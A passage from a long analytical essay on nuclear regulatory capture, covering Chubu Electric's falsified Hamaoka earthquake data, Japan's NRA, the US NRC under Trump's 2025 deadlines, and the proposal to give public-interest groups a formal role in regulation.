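Chubu Electric owns the Hamaoka plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. The company applied in February 2014 to restart Unit 4 and in June 2015 to restart Unit 3. To pass the review, it had to calculate the strongest shaking the reactors should be able to withstand.

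Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and used the set closest to their average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), an outside committee of lawyers found that employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average.

Selective use of simulations is hard to detect on paper, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose unselected simulations give a peak strength of 800 on average, and most fall between 700 and 900. An engineer who wants a lower figure runs many more than 20, picks one with a peak of 700, and adds 19 others that also average about 700. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake. But if the reviewer runs 20 new simulations, their average will almost certainly be close to 800, and the company will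 have to explain the difference.

The committee examined 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208. It could not judge the other 17 because records were missing. The manipulation had begun by about 2012. Whistleblowers inside the company objected in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. According to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026), the NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower and suspended its review in December 2025. By then Unit 4's application had been with the NRA for almost twelve years.

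Chubu's chairman and president resigned in September 2026. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reports that the company filed to withdraw both applications later that month. It intends to apply again. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that in November the company submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced action against seven former executives. The former head of its nuclear civil engineering department must give back the equivalent of a year's salary. On 1 December, Xinhua relayed Japanese press reports, based on unnamed sources, that the NRA's secretariat had placed the case in the most serious of its four categories and that a penalty was expected before the end of the year.

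The deception does not fit well with regulatory capture, because a company with a compliant regulator could have argued openly for a lower figure, and Chubu's employees evidently did not expect that to work. The committee found that top managers had made an early restart a priority and harshly reprimanded the team responsible because the review was taking so long. The NRA's strictness therefore contributed to the pressure on the people who cheated, although their managers decided how to respond to it.

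The case also shows that the NRA, though legally independent, was weakened by its reliance on the applicant's calculations, which it did not repeat. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the lower house, told its nuclear committee on 24 November 2026 that, according to the lawyers' report, Chubu had most feared a check by the NRA, and that some of the misconduct would not have happened if such checks had existed. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, replied that the agency would not run its own analyses but was considering whether to require companies to keep important data traceable. *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, reports the exchange.

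Traceable data would make it harder for a company to run hundreds of simulations and show the regulator only 20, but the company would still control the record. Although the NRA could not check every calculation, it could repeat a few from each application without saying in advance which ones, so the company would have to do all of them honestly.

Tatsumi also caught the NRA mishandling the evidence. He had asked for the papers behind Yamanaka's statement that the manipulated shaking was 10 to 20 per cent too low, a figure Tatsumi said described only one case. According to Shimbun Akahata, an employee had used AI to sharpen a blurred chart from the lawyers' report. The first version contained illegible characters, and a replacement showed acceleration instead of velocity, which Tatsumi's office discovered by comparing it with the original. Yamanaka apologised to the committee on 3 December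 and ordered staff to check anything they produce with AI for accuracy.

### "Homework" and the companies' complaints

The political scientist Kazuto Suzuki led the ten-year inquiry. In its concluding chapter, *Creating the "shape of this country"*, Suzuki criticises the NRA for setting companies "homework", a word he took from Tsuyoshi Shiina, who had worked for the Diet commission. Under this approach, the NRA writes detailed requirements, the company meets them, and everyone treats compliance as proof of safety. Shiina preferred rules that set an objective, such as protecting residents from harm in an accident, and let the company work out how to achieve it.

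Suzuki worries most about accidents nobody has anticipated. If the NRA's requirements omit a danger, a company that aims only to meet them has no reason to look for it. His evidence comes largely from interviews, in which company executives acknowledged that once they had met a requirement, neither they nor the NRA saw a need for further improvement. The admission is useful because it reflects badly on the companies, though they would also benefit from looser rules.

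Suzuki considers the NRC's regulations the better model, but the Kemeny Commission had found the same habit among American companies in 1979. Japan had also tried leaving the method to operators before 2011, when it relied on voluntary severe-accident measures. Rules based on objectives require a regulator that can judge whether a company's answer is good enough, and the NRA did not detect Chubu's false answers for years.

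Suzuki also thinks the NRA has confused independence with isolation. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, told the inquiry that the Japanese regulators had cut themselves off to prove their independence and were "really killing the industry" with expensive demands. Suzuki recommends copying Japan's financial regulator, which regularly discusses future risks with each bank. Frank discussions might reveal dangers earlier, but power companies used such discussions to influence the old regulators, and Suzuki concedes that companies would find it very hard to ask for changes with the public listening.

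Good evidence supports the utilities' complaint about slow reviews. *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* notes that critics found the NRA unpredictable as well as too strict, and says its style owed much to its chairman's personality. If that is right, a future government could change the regulator's behaviour by appointing a different chairman. But long reviews don't prove that the NRA asks too much. At Tsuruga and Hamaoka, the companies' unreliable data gave it good reason to proceed slowly.

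### Cosmetic change or a return of capture

Kurokawa and Ninomiya called the reforms "cosmetic" in 2018. Their strongest evidence was parliament's lack of interest and the international reviewers' criticism of inspections. They also relied on private remarks by foreign experts that Japan's safety requirements were still below international standards. Kurokawa had chaired the commission whose advice parliament was neglecting, so he had reason to be disappointed. Their description fits parliament better than the NRA. The power to require backfitting was a substantial change even in 2018, and the Sendai shutdowns, the ban on TEPCO and the refusal at Tsuruga all came later.

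In February 2025 the government adopted its seventh energy plan, which dropped the aim of relying less on nuclear power and promised to "make maximum use" of it. In *From Fukushima to Policy Reversal*, a 2026 conference paper, the economist Kenichi Oshima treats the plan as a sign that capture is returning. He argues that officials underestimated the cost of nuclear power by using hypothetical model plants, exaggerated the cost of fitting renewable energy into the grid, and made electricity customers pay part of the cost of accidents.

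If Oshima is right about the figures, the public has reason to distrust the plan. But METI and the cabinet are responsible for energy policy, and an estimate that understates the cost of a new reactor is not evidence that the NRA has relaxed a safety rule. Energy prices, climate targets and Japan's dependence on imported fuel give a government reasons to want more nuclear power even without lobbying. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government has been speeding up restarts for some of these reasons.

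Critics have begun to make the same charge against the NRA. Shimbun Akahata reported that on 17 June 2026 Tomo Iwabuchi, a Communist member of the upper house, accused it of streamlining reviews and loosening rules at the industry's request. Some requirements may add delay without adding safety, so the charge would be much stronger if the NRA repeatedly granted companies' requests without a technical reason. The NRA meets in public and publishes records of its talks with companies, so outsiders can look for that pattern much more easily than they could under NISA.

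## The NRC under presidential deadlines since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, and told it to decide every future application for a new reactor within 18 months. Three weeks later he dismissed one of its commissioners. Japanese power companies had tried to influence their regulators mostly in private, but most of the visible pressure on the NRC since 2025 has come from the president and his officials. They want many more reactors, partly to power AI data centres.

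### The new mission and the order

Congress had already changed the NRC's mission through the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024. The act requires the agency to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The word "unnecessarily" lets the NRC impose any limit that safety requires.

Trump quoted the Act in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), but went further than Congress had. He wrote that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and told the agency to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. The NRC could follow the Act's instruction to avoid unnecessary limits and still be indifferent to whether anyone builds a reactor, but a duty to facilitate nuclear power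 gives it some reason to count a refusal as a failure. This brings the NRC closer to the AEC's old dual mandate.

The NRC had to propose its new rules by 23 February 2026 and finish them by 23 November. The rules would give it at most 18 months to decide whether a company may build and run a new reactor, and at most a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC could pause these deadlines only when the applicant was at fault. It could still refuse a licence, but its procedures had to let a "reasonably diligent applicant" succeed before the deadline.

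The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviewers' time, and Trump's order tries to enforce the deadlines by capping the total it may collect. Suppose the cap covers 20,000 hours, and an engineer finds a serious problem after 19,500. Previously the applicant would have paid for all the time needed to resolve it, but now the NRC has to fund any work beyond the remaining 500 hours itself. The cap discourages managers from wasting time, but also from opening a difficult question late in a review.

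### Dismissals and departures

On 13 June 2025, the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, by email. The president's team said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson called the dismissal illegal. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica reported that Hanson had spoken out about the agency's independence, and *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that he had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce.

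A year later, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the president's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The six-to-three ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* also overturned the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The law professor Jud Mathews explains in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the ruling leaves the NRC's commissioners without protection too.

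Since February 2025, a White House office has also reviewed every significant draft NRC rule before the public sees it, and the president decides if the office and the NRC can't agree. Energy Department officials joined the NRC's reform effort, including Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through the cost-cutting team known as DOGE. According to records ProPublica reviewed, Cohen told colleagues at a 2025 meeting to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". The remark shows only what Cohen expected, so it is weaker evidence than an instruction the NRC obeyed would be.

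Many of the agency's experts left. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026, compared with nearly 350 arrivals in the last year of the Biden administration. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 people in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. On either count, roughly a sixth of the staff left. Losses were heaviest in the teams responsible for reactor and materials safety and among people with at least ten years' experience. Meanwhile, the NRC expected more than two dozen applications for small and advanced reactors in the coming years.

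Some of the NRC's staffing trouble began before Trump's second term. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that the agency ranked first among comparable federal agencies as a place to work from 2007 to 2010, but had fallen to 23rd out of 26 by 2023. It also describes a workshop at which former commissioners and staff worried about a "brain drain".

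### The rules of 2026

The NRC changed its procedures first. In April 2026, it loosened the rules for the hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects to a reactor. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) cites both the Act and the order. In June and July, the NRC proposed new requirements for security and environmental reviews.

The NRC issued its largest proposals later than Trump had wanted. On 1 July, more than four months after the February deadline, it released a 553-page proposal on how companies site, build, run and dismantle reactors (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). On 11 September it announced a broad overhaul that would remove requirements it considered outdated and rely more on estimates of risk, for both existing and new plants, according to a summary by Newsroom America.

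In October the NRC finished a rule on reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already tested. Trump had told the agency to look "solely" at the new risks of using such a design commercially and not to revisit risks the departments had addressed. The NRC's rule is milder and, at least on paper, lets it disagree with the departments. Applicants may use the departments' analyses and test data, but they must still show that they meet every NRC requirement, and must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC says it will evaluate each project independently, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The NRC's own notice, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, calls the departments' work "an additional means" of demonstrating safety.

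The NRC kept up this pace after the midterm elections of 3 November, and on 17 November it published the rule narrowing the work of the ACRS, the committee that the Kemeny Commission had wanted to strengthen. Trump had ordered the NRC to cut the committee to the minimum its statute allows. The committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that welcomes the change. The rule also stops the committee from starting general safety studies without the commissioners' approval and cuts back the right it gained after Three Mile Island to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule.

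The NRC expects to save 87.5 hours of review per renewal, or about eleven working days for one person. That is a small saving for giving up an independent review of an old plant, though a company may save more time by not waiting for the ACRS to meet. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule, and the committee had begun limiting its reviews a year earlier under the order. The NRC is taking comments until 17 December and will put the rule into effect on 1 February 2027 unless it receives significant objections.

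Members of Congress from both parties have backed a milder version. In September the House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved a bill that would let the ACRS itself decline to review an application with nothing new or noteworthy in it (Finan 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*). The NRC's rule would instead let the commissioners decide whether to consult the ACRS about a renewal.

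### The Long Mott permit

The NRC's best example in support of the new timetable is Long Mott, a plant of four small gas-cooled reactors that will supply steam to a Dow chemical works in Texas. Dow's subsidiary applied for a construction permit on 31 March 2025, and the NRC accepted the application for review on 13 May, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Accepts for Review Construction Permit Application for Long Mott Generating Station* (2025). In June the agency set an 18-month schedule. It finished the environmental assessment early and had issued the permit by 10 November 2026, when World Nuclear News reported it in *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). No American reactor of this type had received a construction permit for nearly 60 years, and this was the NRC's third permit for an advanced reactor that year.

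The review took just under 18 months after the NRC accepted the application, or a little over 19 after the company applied. It covered only construction, whereas Trump's limit applies to permission to build and operate. The company still needs an operating licence, so the NRC has yet to complete the whole process at this speed.

The order also cannot fully explain the pace of the review, since the company applied before Trump signed it. X-energy, the reactor's designer, reported in *NRC Publishes 18-Month Review Schedule for Xe-100 Construction Permit Application* (2025) that the NRC had based the schedule on a complete, high-quality application and good preparatory talks. The Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) describes Long Mott as a project the department supports, so a refusal would have embarrassed the government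 as well as the company.

### The case that the NRC is too cautious

Reformers point to the licensing record. According to the order, companies completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. An applicant pays for every hour of a review whose length it can't control, and may run out of money before it gets a decision. A large utility can absorb a two-year delay much more easily than a start-up with one design and impatient investors.

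The reformers' strongest argument is that regulators are blamed for accidents but not for the harm done when a safe reactor is never built. After a meltdown, an official inquiry will examine the regulator's decisions, as the Kemeny and Diet commissions did. Nobody holds an inquiry for the people who breathe smoke from the coal plant that ran in place of a reactor, and they will not know whom to blame. A regulator who responds sensibly to these incentives will ask for one more study even when it isn't worth the delay. In the order, Trump made a similar point about pollution from other energy sources, and accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard to the harm this caused.

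An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a new reactor would replace a coal plant whose pollution kills 20 people a year, and two more years of review would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 1,000. The extra review would prevent one death on average, while pollution from the coal plant would kill 40 people during the delay. This comparison is too simple, because an accident would also force people from their homes and might turn the public against other reactors. But a regulator that never makes such a comparison won't know when to end a review.

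Some existing rules also fit new designs badly because the NRC wrote most of its rules for very large water-cooled reactors. A fence of a fixed height may serve little purpose around a reactor buried underground, and a fixed number of operators per reactor makes less sense for a cluster of small reactors with modern controls. Former NRC officials at the workshop that Lutz and Cole describe complained that staff relied too much on written guidance and too little on engineering judgement, and that commissioners were slow to vote. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than a start-up's because they had spent their careers at the agency.

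The argument is weaker as an explanation of why America stopped building reactors. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. The order itself gives him some support, because if the NRC authorised other reactors after 1978 that never entered service, something besides the NRC must have held them back. Trump also offered no evidence that the NRC stretches out reviews to earn fees. The NRC may still be too slow, and speeding it up may be worthwhile, even if its caution is not the main reason so few plants exist.

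The earlier American cases don't refute the reformers' argument either. The NRC was too lenient about particular dangers at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, but an agency can require extensive paperwork and still miss a serious danger. Reform that moved reviewers' time from trivial questions to serious ones would improve both speed and safety. One official who works on reactor licensing told ProPublica that the changes were coming too fast to tell whether they removed unnecessary steps or reduced public safety.

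### The critics and Nieh's reply

Critics object more to the loss of anyone who can safely say no than to the deadlines. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told ProPublica that "we do not know whose interests it is serving". Staff told the outlet that they now hesitate to raise anything the industry or the White House might dislike. They spoke anonymously and may not be typical, but better evidence of this kind of fear is rare.

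Some critics want more nuclear power. Scott Morris, formerly the NRC's second most senior career operations official, voted for Trump twice and broadly supports deregulation, but warns that political appointees could sway the agency's decisions. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear group, favours faster licensing but wants the White House to restore more of the NRC's independence. She fears that nuclear power will lose public support without that independence.

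Mathews adds that the industry has relied on a cautious NRC for so long that many companies have lost the habit of analysing their own risks. He overlooks INPO, through which companies that run reactors inspect one another. But some of the new applicants have never run a reactor, so they have no operating record for peers to judge. Mathews thinks courts can still overturn a licence that breaks the law, and that insurers may charge careless companies more. Both would probably act late, and judges are poorly placed to assess a reactor design.

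Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, rejects the charge. In April he told a House committee that the agency was not under attack. In June he said that "independence does not mean isolation" and that the NRC was not isolating itself from "the needs and interests of the country" (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He also said that faster licensing would not compromise safety.

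Nieh is right that a regulator may listen to a government's priorities and organise its work around them. Suzuki criticised Japan's NRA for listening too little. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein, of the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, goes further and argues that the NRC was never wholly independent, which he doesn't necessarily consider a problem. But neither argument deals with dismissal. A commissioner who knows what the president wants can still vote against an unsafe reactor, provided the vote won't get him fired. In September 2025 the NRC's two Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them at any time if they crossed him, including over safety rules.

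### Capture or political direction

ProPublica found evidence that the industry helped shape the president's plans. Leaders of many nuclear companies saw drafts of his 2025 executive orders and had the chance to suggest edits. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on the board of Oklo, a reactor company, until he took office. An Energy Department memo argued for looser radiation limits partly because they could save one start-up, Valar Atomics, $1 million to $2 million per reactor on shielding.

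Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture can cover influence that reaches a regulator through the White House. The companies sought lighter regulation, but there is no proof that their edits changed the orders or that the resulting rules harm the public. The benchmark for capture has also changed. Since 2024 the law has required the NRC to avoid unnecessary limits on nuclear power, so a company that asks it to drop a useless requirement is asking for what Congress wanted.

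The government also has its own reasons for wanting reactors, including electricity for AI and competition with other countries. Its control over the NRC has sometimes slowed rulemaking. By May 2025 the commissioners were ready to publish a long-awaited proposal to regulate fusion separately from ordinary reactors. The proposal went to the White House for review in July and was still there in February 2026. An agency that simply served the industry would have had little reason to allow this delay.

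Political direction therefore describes the NRC since 2025 better than capture does. It is plausible but unproven that the industry has captured the White House's nuclear policy. Both political direction and capture make it risky for a reviewer to raise a problem that is expensive to fix, but they call for different remedies. Publishing records of officials' meetings with companies, or banning officials from taking industry jobs, would do little about a president who can fire commissioners. Voters can replace a president, which they can't do to a trade association, but they need to see what he changed. That is harder now that the White House reviews draft rules before they become public.

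### How anyone would know that safety judgements had changed

The evidence so far shows that the NRC is under new pressure and has new procedures and fewer staff, but not that it has approved anything its engineers thought unsafe. As after Three Mile Island, several years without an accident would be only weak evidence of safety.

The records of individual reviews would reveal more. If managers regularly overruled engineers' written findings as a deadline approached, or the NRC issued permits with more safety questions still open, it would be replacing judgement with speed. The AEC approved the Fermi reactor in 1956 on the promise that open questions would be answered later, and the review of Long Mott's operating licence will show whether the NRC still insists on getting such answers. A fall in formal dissents would be ambiguous, because staff might either disagree less often or keep their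 disagreements to themselves.

Rule changes should be judged differently, by whether the NRC has a new technical reason for them. According to ProPublica, the Energy Department has considered raising the public's radiation exposure limit fivefold, and the department's internal documents suggest that the NRC will probably follow. Scientists disagree about the harm from very low doses, so a higher limit is not necessarily wrong. But if the NRC adopted one mainly because shielding is expensive, it would be changing how much risk it accepts without new evidence about that risk. The same test applies to inspections. One draft would cut the time spent inspecting emergency preparations by 56 per cent, which would be justified only if the NRC could show that inspectors had rarely found problems in those hours.

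Stephen Burns, another former chairman, proposes watching how the NRC handles designs that companies submit after the Energy Department or the military has approved them. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators in 2025 that he had objected when Cohen said the agency would "sort of rubber-stamp" such designs. Someone familiar with the meeting disputes Wright's account. If the NRC's reviewers find problems that the departments overlooked, and companies have to fix them even when that means missing a deadline, the agency is still exercising its own judgement. If the NRC repeatedly approves designs without changes, outsiders will need to see the reviewers' calculations to know whether the designs were good or the reviewers had stopped checking them.

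## What the nuclear cases have in common and where they differ

The weaknesses in how regulators approved Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi became widely known only after the accidents, when investigators could question officials and obtain their documents. Eight features of approval regimes recur across those two histories, the corroded lid at Davis-Besse, and the record of today's American and Japanese regulators. In the table, "yes" means a feature clearly affected the regulator's work, "partly" means it was weaker or applied only some of the time, and "unclear" means there is too little evidence to tell.

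| Case | Dual mandate | Review after money is committed | Scope set by the applicant | Dependence on the applicant's information | Unresolved problems deferred | No duty to backfit | Public assurances that make new rules embarrassing | Weak outside challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Unit 2, 1968–79 | Until 1975 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
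| Davis-Besse, 2001–02 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Fukushima Daiichi upgrades, 2002–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan's blackout rule, 1990–2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan's NRA since 2012 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly no | No | Unclear | Partly |
| The NRC since 2025 | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |

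Only the Fukushima upgrades have all eight features. Adding up the features would be misleading, though, because some cause others. For instance, a regulator that cannot require backfitting has little choice but to let problems at old plants wait.

### How the features bend decisions

In every case the regulator depended at least partly on the applicant's information. A company's blind spots or lies can therefore pass into the regulator's conclusions, as happened with FirstEnergy's account of its reactor lid and Chubu Electric's earthquake waves. The evidence for this is very strong. Dependence limits what even a well-run regulator can catch, but it can't explain why some regulators fail and others don't, because those with good records depend on applicants too.

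The evidence against deferring problems is more useful because the outcomes differ. A company loses money while an unanswered question delays its licence, and saves money once the regulator lets it answer later. The NRC's generic issues stayed open for years, and TEPCO moved its own deadline to 2016. But when Kyushu Electric missed a deadline at Sendai, the NRA made it shut down both reactors until the work was done. That is only one deadline, and the NRA had legal powers that NISA lacked, but it is the clearest sign in any of the cases that changing a company's incentives changes how long a problem lasts.

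Refusing a plant permission to run costs far more once a company has paid for it, although the danger is the same, so officials want stronger evidence before they refuse. At Davis-Besse, officials acknowledged that they had considered the owner's costs. At Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission could say only that money "may" have influenced the final review. Officials can still refuse, as the NRA did when it turned down Tsuruga's reactor long after the company had built it.

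An applicant that helps set the scope of a review can keep a weakness out of it without hiding anything. This is why the valves at Unit 2 did not get strict review, and why most of the equipment at Fukushima Daiichi did not get it in TEPCO's interim reports. The effect on the review is well documented, but the applicant's responsibility for it is less certain, because NRC staff who looked at one valve at a time might have classified Unit 2's equipment just as its owners did.

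If a regulator has no duty to backfit, which means applying new standards to existing plants, those standards protect only people who live near new plants. Japan's experience is strong evidence of this. The American record shows that the power to backfit is not enough, because in the 1970s the NRC could apply new requirements to old plants but usually didn't check systematically whether it should.

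Past assurances of safety have been shown to affect decisions only in Japan. The evidence there is good because it comes from both sides, in interviews with officials and in the companies' negotiating plans. American licensing boards refused to hear challenges to the regulations themselves, which may have made adopting a stricter rule less embarrassing for the NRC.

When a company and its regulator make the same mistake, it can go uncorrected if outsiders have little power to challenge them. Showing that outsiders had little influence is much easier than showing that they would have found the fault. The best evidence that outsiders can find such faults comes from Hamaoka, where a whistleblower exposed in 2025 what the NRA's reviewers had missed for years.

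### What separating the mandates left unfixed

A dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power gives officials a reason to treat every refusal as a failure of their own programme. The AEC's 1956 vote on the Fermi reactor is an example. But if the dual mandate had been the main cause of lenient licensing, the NRC should have reviewed plants very differently once Congress had freed it from promotion. In 1979, four years after the separation, it was still licensing plants with open safety questions. Congress had removed one of the features in the table but left most of the others in place, along with the AEC's staff.

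In 2011 NISA was still inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it did worse than the NRC. That fits the idea that separation helps. But Japan also lacked clear legal power to order backfits, and lawsuits were a concern there, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from NISA's place in the ministry. The effect of separation is also hard to isolate in the NRA's record, because parliament changed the regulator's ministry, its legal powers and the openness of its meetings at the same time, while the public was furious with TEPCO.

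A formally separate regulator can still depend on the industry for funding. In 2011 the NRC received 90 per cent of its funding from industry fees, which Brookings thought might compromise its independence. Brookings also described a commissioner who had voted on a matter that benefited three companies while negotiating for a job with two of them.

The American response to Fukushima shows how a separate regulator acted when it had just seen what could go wrong. The NRC ordered plants to prepare to cope indefinitely without their permanent power sources, and the industry had its own programme, FLEX, which relied partly on portable equipment. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a National Research Council study for the US National Academies, called these steps useful but found that neither specifically required plants to protect their batteries and the wiring that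 distributes battery power, although the tsunami had disabled the batteries at two of the Fukushima reactors. The plan for the Peach Bottom plant assumed that its batteries would survive.

The industry's guidance included some ways of running a plant without batteries, and the work was unfinished when the National Research Council reviewed it. Still, a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power had left the loss of battery power, a recent and well-known failure at Fukushima, partly outside the scope of its order. An outside committee noticed the gap and recommended that other experts review whether the resulting changes were complete.

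### Accidents choose the cases

Investigators usually study a regulator after something has gone wrong, so the best-documented regulators are a biased sample. Suppose that 40 out of 50 regulators put off difficult safety problems, and that five of the 50 have accidents purely by chance. Investigators would find postponed problems in about four of the five cases and would probably blame them, even though postponement had no effect on which regulators had accidents. To learn whether postponement matters, someone would have to check how many of the 45 regulators without accidents also postponed problems.

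The bias also hides captured regulators that have avoided disaster by luck. If FirstEnergy had found only small cracks in February 2002, few people would have heard how NRC staff voted on its offer. Brookings notes that failures can go undetected until a crisis exposes them, as happened in the 2008 financial crisis. It also cites the NRC's Inspector General, who found 24 instances in which nuclear plants had failed to report defective equipment. The NRC had not penalised any operator for such a failure in the previous eight years, and no presidential commission investigated why because no disaster had followed.

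An accident can even affect whether people call a regulator captured. Reiss (2012) argues in *The Benefits of Capture* that capture and healthy collaboration differ only in degree, or in how people judge the results afterwards. Her main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which promised not to punish airlines for safety problems they reported voluntarily. Between 1990 and 2009 it made such agreements with 73 carriers, and the programmes produced roughly 900,000 reports. A critic could describe this as letting airlines escape punishment, and after a crash many people would. Yet the reports contained information the FAA could not get any other way, and fatal accidents were extremely rare. Reiss admits that she cannot prove the programmes made them rare, since many other things had changed.

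Historians have corrected some verdicts of capture by going back to the records. Moss and Carpenter describe the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. For decades, people blamed the decision on established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and a co-author found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. The stations would have had little need to, because every major group involved, including listeners, supported the decision.

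Regulators' behaviour just after a disaster is not typical either. A study of American mine inspections in the same volume found that regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised accidents. Some of the NRA's strictness may have the same cause, in which case it could fade as people forget Fukushima.

These biases have little effect on the account of each case, since an inquiry can establish that TEPCO moved a deadline whether or not other companies did the same. But they make the six nuclear cases unsuitable for estimating how common capture is or how much any of the eight features raises the risk of an accident.

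### A seat for public-interest groups

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for accident counts to show which remedies for capture work better, but research on other kinds of regulation can draw on far more decisions. The best-known proposal for dealing with capture comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). It starts from the dilemma that regulators and companies learn to cooperate when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, but these conditions also encourage capture and corruption.

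An earlier study by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky covered 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. A nuclear regulator with resident inspectors fits much of this description. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the result is consistent with either capture or productive cooperation, so reluctance to prosecute does not by itself show which had developed.

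They model regulation as a repeated game. The company can comply or evade, and the regulator can cooperate or punish. Both do best over time if they cooperate, provided that the regulator punishes evasion promptly and forgives a company that returns to compliance. Capture enters the model as a change in what the regulator cares about. A partly captured regulator values an outcome at

*αF + (1 − α)P*

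where *F* is the outcome's value to the company, *P* its value to the public, and *α* the degree of capture, from 0 to 1.

A small degree of capture can be enough to stop a regulator from enforcing the rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is evading the rules. If the regulator does nothing, the company gains 5 and the public gets 0. If the regulator punishes the company, each gets 1. If the regulator gives the company's interests a weight of *α* and the public's a weight of 1 − *α*, it values doing nothing at 5*α* and punishment at 1, so it will stop punishing once *α* passes 0.2. An official who gives the company's interests a quarter of the weight would therefore let it cheat. The model also allows for beneficial capture, in which some sympathy for companies keeps a regulator from harassing those that are cooperating.

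Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism", which would give a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and sue the company on the same terms as the regulator. A company that wanted to cheat would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If winning over each body costs $1 million and cheating is worth $3 million, a company facing only the regulator would gain $2 million by cheating. With three such groups also able to sue, it would have to spend $4 million and would lose $1 million. A group that the company won over would also risk losing its place to a rival.

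The authors describe their case as "purely theoretical", and the evidence they discuss is mixed. A study by the political scientist John Scholz of workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states found that it prevented injuries less effectively where workers were more involved. However, Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may itself produce complaints. Filing a complaint also gives workers much less influence than taking part in decisions. Another critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that the proposal underestimates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence and is unlikely to make regulation serve the public better.

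Tripartism would have helped with some of the nuclear failures more than others. In November 2001, a group with these rights could have seen the NRC's draft order to shut Davis-Besse and the poor photographs of its lid, and gone to court to enforce the licence, which allowed no leakage from the nozzles. But the simplest form of the proposal covers only the enforcement of existing rules, and at Three Mile Island and in Japan's blackout case, the rules did not cover the danger. Ayres and Braithwaite think their idea might extend to writing rules, but say this would require a broader range of groups.

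They also warn that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no information or power of its own, and suggest public funding for technical advisers. The intervenors in American licensing cases of the 1970s had legal rights but little money for expert witnesses. A formal role in regulation would probably have changed little unless they also had engineers to advise them.

### The revolving door

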